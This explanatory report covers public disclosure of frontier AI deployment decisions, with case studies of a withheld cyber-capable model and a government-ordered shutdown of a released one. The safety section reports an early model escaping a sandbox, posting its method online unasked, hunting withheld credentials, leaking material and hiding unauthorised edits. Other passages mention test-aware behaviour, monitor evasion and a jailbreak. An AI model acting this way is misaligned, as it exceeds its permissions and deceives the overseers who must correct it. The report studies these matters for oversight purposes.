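# Public disclosure of high-stakes AI deployment decisions, and how people can respond

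## Which decisions are at issue and what people need in order to contest them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer of such a model has to decide whether staff may start working with it, which outside organisations may have it, whether to sell it to everyone, and what it may be used for. Deployment means putting a model to real use, inside or outside the company. A deployment decision is high-stakes if it could seriously affect people who did not make the model, many of whom will never use it. For example, a model that excels at finding flaws in software matters to any hospital that runs the software, and the hospital may not know that the model exists.

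### The decisions

The earliest decision is to begin internal deployment, in which only the developer's staff use the model, often for AI research. The developer may then give chosen partners access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, records several of these "trusted-access" releases in the first five months of 2026, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. The most familiar decision is to release a model to the general public.

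Withholding a finished model is a decision too. It keeps the model from people who would misuse it and from people who would benefit, and it can leave the developer as the only user. Withdrawal takes a model away from customers who may have come to rely on it, and the developer does not always choose it. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which was widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. When a developer supplies a military or a welfare office, the customer makes much of the decision, and the people affected never deal with the developer.

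### Why internal use is the hardest to see

When a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors run comparisons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use gets none of this scrutiny. Outsiders therefore learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticised the practice of testing a model just before its public release. A powerful model can endanger outsiders as soon as a company possesses it, whereas pre-release testing makes sense for products like cars, when the main danger is to the customer. A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An employee may misuse the model in secret,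 or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it and sabotage later research. A test after months of internal use comes too late to guard against these dangers. METR added that a company can end the risks of internal use by no longer using the model, but the weights can still be stolen.

Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI systems, defined internal deployment as access to or use of a system by its developer alone. It observed that such systems may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. The primer concentrated on two dangers. The first is loss of control through recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps to build its successor, the successor takes over the work, and the cycle speeds up until people can no longer follow it. The second is that a company, or a small group within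 it, accumulates power rivalling a state's before anyone outside notices.

Much of that was forecast in April 2025. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic then used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

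Internal systems are also hard to regulate because they have no launch date. A duty to disclose usually attaches to a date or a version, but engineers can continuously retrain these systems and connect them to other systems. Defining internal deployment is difficult too. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to define it by the task. They include any model doing privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it. Under Apollo's narrower definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed the day it goes on sale, even though it may keep permissions inside the company that no customer has.

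### Who learns of a decision, and when

Disclosure can mean anything from a board memo to a press release. A company's board can stop a deployment outright, but it is part of the company. An outside evaluator can test the developer's claims, usually with the developer's permission and under a promise of confidentiality. A regulator can compel answers within the limits of its statute, and a legislature can change the statute, though slowly. People directly harmed by a model need to know what happened to them and who is responsible. The general public can vote, protest, take its business elsewhere or prepare for the deployment.

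No single document will serve every audience. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who come from corporate sustainability reporting, note that benchmark scores may help a researcher but mean little to an investor or a policymaker. Charnock and colleagues would therefore split the information, with summaries for the public and detail for regulators and trusted third parties. They ask how long internal models run without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to get the model to fool its own monitors. Apollo Research had proposed something narrower, sharing safety-critical information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Affected groups would then learn little directly and would have to trust the agency to act for them.

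Disclosures also differ in timing, whoever their audience is. Disclosure before a decision can change it. Disclosure at release lets people protect themselves from the first day but comes too late to change the decision. Sometimes disclosure comes after release. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) criticises Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety test results weeks after releasing the model. Disclosure after harm mostly helps with compensation and learning.

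Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear about a new capability closer to the time the developer notices it. METR is more cautious and compares disclosure of AI capabilities to responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw does not necessarily announce it at once. Under a fixed quarterly schedule, six weeks of internal use can begin and end between reports. This is one reason to prefer the rule that Charnock and colleagues suggest for benchmark scores, which is to report at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

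### What it takes to contest a decision

To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone who must answer and can change it, which takes more than knowing about the decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article that later writers on AI have taken up, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can question the actor and debate the answers, then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, a veto, or the work of an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone but often secures redress. Publishing a document is not enough to meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it and the publisher need not reply.

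A forum for contesting decisions needs information about how they were made. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's scheme to grade several systems of AI oversight, including the rules around COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. A defendant can appeal against a sentence, but trade secrecy hides how the program reached its score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method either, but it allowed the program's use with written warnings and forbade judges to treat the score as decisive. Rost rates the US regulator of medical devices much higher because it reviews products before sale, keeps a database of adverse events and can order recalls. The grades are one analyst's judgement, as he acknowledges, but the difference between the two systems is clear.

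Bovens defines accountability as an actor explaining itself after the fact. He classes consultation beforehand as participation, which carries no duty to justify and no judgement. That is a serious gap for deployment decisions, since nobody can recall stolen model weights. But Bovens also describes an intermediate case, in which some parliaments require ministers to defend their position in committee before a European meeting, and a minister who fails to convince the committee may have to change that position.

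An affected group therefore needs notice while the decision can still change, and enough detail to see what the decision means for it. It also needs someone who has a duty to answer, and a body that can provide a remedy by halting or changing the decision or, failing that, ordering compensation. Rost, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls the resulting power "contestatory control". If nobody has to answer, people can use the detail only to comment on the decision, and if the answer comes after the model is in use, they may get only an apology.

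Most affected groups need a court, regulator or legislature to take up their complaint because, as Bovens observes, public panels and stakeholder groups often have no power to judge or sanction. They also have to work out who is responsible, a difficulty he calls the problem of many hands. If one company builds a model, a contractor adapts it and an agency uses it, each can blame the others.

Publication may still have an effect where these conditions fail. When Dutch and British inspectors put their reports on individual schools online, there was little sign that parents used them to complain or to move their children, but local school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Publication affected the schools without giving parents a way to overturn decisions.

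### When secrecy can be justified

Some decisions cannot be fully disclosed without defeating their purpose. For example, publishing a list of unrepaired software flaws that a model has found would help anyone who read it to exploit them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined the equivalent problem in government in a 1999 essay, later reprinted as a book chapter, *Democratic Secrecy* (2004). Citizens need to know what officials are doing to hold them to account, but they may also want policies that work only in secret. This conflict, in a phrase quoted by Sagar (2007) in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself".

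Secrecy can then have a democratic justification if it meets two conditions, which *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) finds in Thompson's essay. First, the secrecy must be necessary, perhaps to a policy that citizens would accept if they had the chance to consider it. Second, there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the government may hide the content but must be open about its secrecy. The US government long failed to meet the second condition. Thompson wrote that, until recently, its criteria for classifying documents had been secret.

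Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned the idea into a test. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but they must disclose the policy itself and the fact that they are withholding details, so that citizens can judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret shallow if people know that it exists and deep if they do not. A developer keeps a shallow secret if it announces an unreleased model, describes roughly what the model can do and the rules under which staff use it, and withholds the weights and attack methods. If it uses an unannounced model for its own research, the secret is deep, and outsiders cannot ask about the model because they do not know it exists.

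Sagar doubts that the test can constrain officials much. He argues that only those who keep a secret can say how much damage disclosure would do, since anyone else would have to see it first. He compares this to asking the suspect to provide the evidence. Citizens who demand reasons tend to get very general ones. He reports that American officials refused for half a century to reveal even the size of the intelligence budget, arguing that a single figure would start a debate about what lay behind it.

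Mokrosinska looks for substitutes for immediate public disclosure. Officials can publish secret material once it is no longer sensitive, which exposes wrongdoing but seldom in time to stop it. Or they can show it straight away to a small oversight committee, which can act early. But the committee depends on the officials for its information and may grow too close to them, so she favours giving seats to opposition parties.

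These arguments apply only partly to AI companies because they concern elected governments. On Mokrosinska's account, a government's right to keep secrets comes from the citizens who authorised it to rule, and no electorate authorised an AI developer. A developer can cite security or property rights to justify secrecy, but it can claim that the public agreed to the rules of its secrecy only if a law has set them.

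### Why visible events move policy

Even a well-designed forum does little if nobody is paying attention. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that statistics about a problem are often not enough to draw attention to it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts his view that problems "need a little push", which may come from a crisis or disaster. Kingdon called such a crisis or disaster a focusing event. It can open a short window for change, in which advocates have to connect the problem with a policy they already have ready while the political mood is favourable.

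Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event precisely enough to measure. It is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a definable place or group or reveals that it could, and officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The last condition means that no one has a head start in preparing the official version. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most such events changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, which then worked to widen the issue or contain it.

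The standard example of a disaster that changed policy is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw wide political attention, but they do not often change the law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience rather than single events. They studied COVID-19, which had a profound effect on the legislative and media agendas but built up over time and did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. When they wrote, the pandemic had not yet prompted much learning about similar hazards.

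Internal deployment fits the definition worse than a pandemic does. Suppose that over eighteen months a developer's models go from writing a tenth of its research code to writing nearly all of it. The change has no date, location or identifiable victim, and the company knows about it long before anyone else. In Kingdon's terms it is an indicator, like the unemployment rate, but no public office publishes it. DeLeo and colleagues write that indicators that mount quickly can put an issue on the agenda much as a disaster does, and they give the 2014 Ebola epidemic as an example. For that to happen here, someone outside the company would have to be tracking the change. A rule requiring developers to report how they use their own models would, among other things, provide the figures needed to track it.

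People can notice public events, such as a release, a demonstration or an accident, without a disclosure rule. Developers have more influence over some of these events than others. A company chooses when to launch a product and how to describe it, but it rarely has that control over an accident.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

The most practical reason to disclose is that it lets outsiders check AI companies' work. Wildeford told Transformer that the companies currently "both do the homework and grade the homework". A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents discovered several new vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report.

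There is a case for giving affected people a say even if they find no errors. A developer that builds a dangerous model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. METR says these people deserve to know what the developer is doing to limit the risk, and that the public has a right to understand such a change so that it can "give input or prepare".

People who cannot change a deployment decision can still benefit from preparing for it. METR gives the example of an image generator without its usual restrictions. If the public knows such a tool exists, people can learn to distrust photographs instead of believing the first convincing fake. Preparing for biological or computer attacks is more expensive and takes longer, so early warning is more valuable.

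But disclosure also helps attackers. A description of how a company monitors its models is useful to anyone who wants to evade the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among the possible readers. Thieves can learn where to look just from hearing that a powerful model exists. METR, which wants more openness, concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection.

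Public disclosures also reach a developer's competitors, and details of where the developer uses AI in its training process may be trade secrets that were expensive to work out. Publishing these details could also endanger the public. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same, so a disclosure measure meant to slow a race between developers could speed it up.

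Accurate disclosure can also mislead. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure works well against ordinary trade secrecy but not here, because the developer can publish everything it measured and still not know how the model behaves outside tests. Readers who take the published score as proof of safety may be worse off than readers who had no score and stayed wary.

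Finally, a duty to publish bad results gives developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more to report than one that tests little, and will attract more questions from regulators and the press. Unless the rules also require the tests, careful companies will be at a disadvantage, and others will learn to run fewer evaluations or stop them early.

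## Claude Mythos Preview: used internally for weeks, then announced and withheld

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then decided not to offer it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company did publish a long account of the model, so readers can compare what Anthropic knew with what it told outsiders, and when.

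### From first use to announcement

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after holding it back for 24 hours to check that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never run such a check before. Staff could use earlier models as soon as tests during training looked good enough.

The public learned of the model by accident, through Beatrice Nolan's March 26 report in Fortune, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store because its publishing software made uploads public by default. One, a draft blog post, described Mythos as the company's most powerful model and warned that it was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed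 human error, closed the data store to searches and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

After thirty days, the leak turned Mythos from what Gutmann and Thompson call a deep secret into a shallow one. The leak does not seem to have changed the decision, because the draft already included a plan to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after a programme that gives chosen organisations access to the model for defensive security work. The programme began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including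 some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a finding. The hash does not reveal the finding, so outsiders could know that the company was withholding something without learning how to attack anyone. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

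Anthropic published the system card, which runs to more than 240 pages, on the same day. It was the company's first for a model it was not making generally available. In a footnote, the company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold Mythos. The decision was discretionary, so outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy.

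In 2019, OpenAI similarly held back the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over several months. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's announcement.

### Who knew, and who could use the model

Partner companies knew about Mythos first. Many had been using it for several weeks by April 7, and Anthropic did not name them all. Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the start, according to a source quoted in The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), but JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had identified.

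The US government also had some warning. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with American officials, and it had given the model to outside testers, including government organisations. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Clark later confirmed the company had briefed the Trump administration. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official told the outlet that the briefings had included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect systems ranging from banks to power plants.

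Although CISA had been briefed, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two weeks after the announcement that it still did not have the model. The National Security Agency was using the model, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but it was unclear whether this explained the delay. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had not set clear parameters for CISA's use of Mythos. By early July, a CISA team was using it to scan government code and had found many vulnerabilities, according to sources in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). CISA, which advises infrastructure operators, started well after some of the companies it advises.

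Foreign authorities did not get equal access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, evaluated it and published the results. European Union officials met Anthropic on April 15, eight days after the announcement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. By mid-May the European Commission had held "four or five meetings" with the company but still had no access, Peder Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

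### What those left out could do

Those without access could ask for it, and many did so publicly. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access. Members of the European Parliament demanded equal terms and invited Anthropic to a meeting, which the company declined because of the short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August, four months after the announcement, and would then obtain access if it needed to. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered EU authorities its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

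Anthropic made concessions after some of the pressure. It agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was due to be the first EU body to receive the model. But British banks were still waiting in May, when the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, spoke of an apparent political hold-up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says* (2026). In July, according to a report carried by Euronext, the few banks in Britain with access were mainly local operations of American lenders.

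Maintainers of smaller open-source projects had less influence than a central bank. They could apply for access through an existing Anthropic programme, and the company donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic decided on the applications, and its announcement offered no way to appeal to anyone else. Many forums, in Bovens's sense, were asking questions, but none could yet pass judgement and impose a consequence.

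People without access to the model could still prepare, provided they knew it existed. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) circulated a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, warning public bodies that gaps in patching and in oversight of suppliers could now harm them sooner.

### What Anthropic disclosed, category by category

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, they describe the benefits and risks of disclosure and ways to reduce the risks. Several of their examples come from Mythos. Most of what Anthropic published about the model did not appear until April 7.

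Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to those on sale and where they are far ahead. It would also give their scores on a few public benchmarks and the share of its internal computing they use. Outsiders could then spot a sudden jump and estimate how fast the company is automating AI research. However, computing figures expose a company's strategy, and demanding benchmarks are expensive to run. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures and telling auditors about a new model family some time before the public.

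Anthropic did well to publish detailed benchmark results, compare Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, and describe the leap in cyber capabilities. It also disclosed that staff reported, on average, a fourfold gain in productivity. But it did not say how many false alarms the model raised before anyone filtered its output, which matters for judging the danger, as the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure does not measure false alarms before filtering. A tool that reports hundreds of imaginary flaws for each real one still needs skilled people to run it.

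Usage covers the tasks a model performs, how long it works without human steering, and how much of its work people check. This information helps outsiders judge how far an accident could spread, but a company that admits its model works with little supervision may attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company would still face some embarrassment even if it kept the details out of public reports.

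Anthropic disclosed less in this category. It wrote that staff had "widely used" the model late in its development, and it described their use of coding tools that let the model act on internal systems. In its accounts of the release decision and the internal review, Anthropic did not give the share of changes to the training process that a human expert checked. Charnock and colleagues include that share among the four disclosures they would prioritize, because they expect it to be valuable to outsiders and to place little burden on companies.

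The third category, safety mitigations, includes monitoring, restrictions on what a model can do, and attempts to defeat both. The details help attackers as well as outside experts, so Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually publish its alignment practices without exposing a weakness, but it should send sensitive details of its safeguards to trusted reviewers through secure channels.

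Anthropic was frank about what had gone wrong, but only afterwards. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to break out of a sealed computer and contact the researcher. It did so by gaining broad internet access, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for login credentials Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and one published internal technical material against a user's wishes. In another case, the model hid its unauthorised edits from a file's change history.

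Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It was fairly confident that the model had taken reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal, and it believed the final version was much better. But it admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

Governance, the last category, covers who may use a model, which uses the company forbids, how staff can raise concerns and how often the company revises its rules. Outsiders can use this information to judge whether a company's controls are adequate and how few people hold power over its best systems. But a company with weak controls may defend itself by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. The suggested remedy is a confidential review by outsiders, which makes it less risky for companies to be candid.

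Charnock and colleagues cite the 24-hour review of Mythos as a useful governance disclosure. A team of specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders then approved wider use. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested long sessions of independent work enough, and that the most concerning behaviour had emerged only in the monitored use that followed. Anthropic disclosed much less about how it chose its partners. The announcement described the kinds of organisation involved but gave no full list or selection criteria, and Defense One called the process non-public.

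If Anthropic had reported on February 24, it would have passed on the reassuring result of a review that missed the worst problems. Charnock and colleagues discuss other researchers' proposal that a developer update its report when new evidence undermines its published safety case (its argument that a use of the model is safe enough). Such a rule could have brought the problems to light later, because the early incidents would probably have met its condition in March. No such public report was due, although California requires quarterly summaries to the state on risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even a prompt report is hard for outsiders to verify without access to the model.

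### Whether Anthropic should have made the choice

The main argument for holding Mythos back is that repairs take time. A general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, when, according to Cyber Daily, 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. An unpatched flaw still leaves a system exposed, so this evidence favours caution about general release and also shows why giving defenders access alone was not enough. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the defenders' advantage would not last long.

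There is also a case for being selective about foreign governments. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to use only the best outside testers and to reduce the chance of a leak. He argued that Britain's institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was untested. A commentary from CEPA, a policy research organisation, suggested that leaving Europe out may have been rational because Europe needed a secure facility for testing such models.

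Schneier and Lie accept that holding the model back was responsible. They object to one private company deciding which infrastructure is defended first, when the people who rely on a hospital or power grid will be harmed by anything it misses. They argue that the problem is more serious because language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and open-source projects, and the largest partners make much of that software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems often run on code that is less like the training data. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise that the model lacks. Schneier and Lie therefore want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

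Anthropic's next steps lend some support to their criticism. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors it said the first group had not represented well. In October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals could apply to join. Both changes widened access on terms that Anthropic still set.

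Other critics doubted that the model was so dangerous. Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that protections a real attacker would face had been switched off in one showcased test, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models with freely available weights could reproduce much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding bugs. Explaining a flaw that someone has already located is also easier than finding it in a large body of code. Schneier nevertheless came to call the alarm mostly "marketing hype" in an interview titled *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*.

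The best independent evidence from that spring is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended one. A newer version later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, which is further evidence against the claim that Mythos was nothing special.

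Another complaint, that outsiders cannot tell a company's real concerns from fear used as marketing, has held up better. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus passed it on from a friend and concluded that the government should oversee releases, because the public otherwise depends on the judgement of individual chief executives.

By the end of April the government was involved, though not through any formal oversight process. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports, citing an anonymous official, that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. The reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied in a press statement, quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is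 not a constraint". The companies waiting for access had to follow the dispute in the news.

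## Claude Fable 5: shut down by a government order without published reasons

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, two months after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep the new model from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. When customers regained access on July 1, the department had not published the order or the evidence behind it. Most of the secrecy about the shutdown came from the government, unlike the secrecy about Mythos Preview, which came from Anthropic.

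### From launch to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch by attacking them. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

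Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

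In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable stayed unavailable until he lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

### What the law required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule, so there is no hearing first. Anthropic could apply to BIS for licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce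 Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), but the order would stand until BIS revised or withdrew it.

The letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that concern a factual basis, but calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person "without precedent".

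Whether the department had to consult anyone first is disputed. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18, citing a part of the 2018 Act that they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice. They asked whether he had followed it and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

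It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat remote access to software as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to change this. The department might reply that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein, however, calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible",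 partly because some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

### Conflicting accounts of the reason

Lutnick did give Anthropic a reason, though not a detailed one. Freifeld and Shepardson, Reuters reporters who saw a copy of his letter, write in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he was worried China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models for military intelligence. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind, though a gap in the safeguards would help a foreign spy.

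David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account under his own name on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler later told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

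Unnamed officials were harsher. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this. Nolan also relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. This suspicion would be the best reason for the government's haste, but it is among the most poorly supported claims in the affair.

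Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, known flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release, and another source told Fortune that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to pull it. At the end of June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But the company had tried the same task on eight other models, some much weaker, and all could do it.

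Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more restricted model. The two accounts cannot both be right, and a published government assessment would have helped outsiders choose between them.

### Who assessed the danger, and how much they could have said

Critics noted that no technical agency had visibly taken part in the decision. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that this order gave Commerce only a consultative role in developing the classified tests, and that the department acted against Fable before the testing process could have begun. When a committee member asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred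 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. S&P Global does not report him saying that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter.

CAISI may have advised Lutnick privately, but its publicly known work on the dispute came later. It tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported this fairly, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards the department had treated as inadequate.

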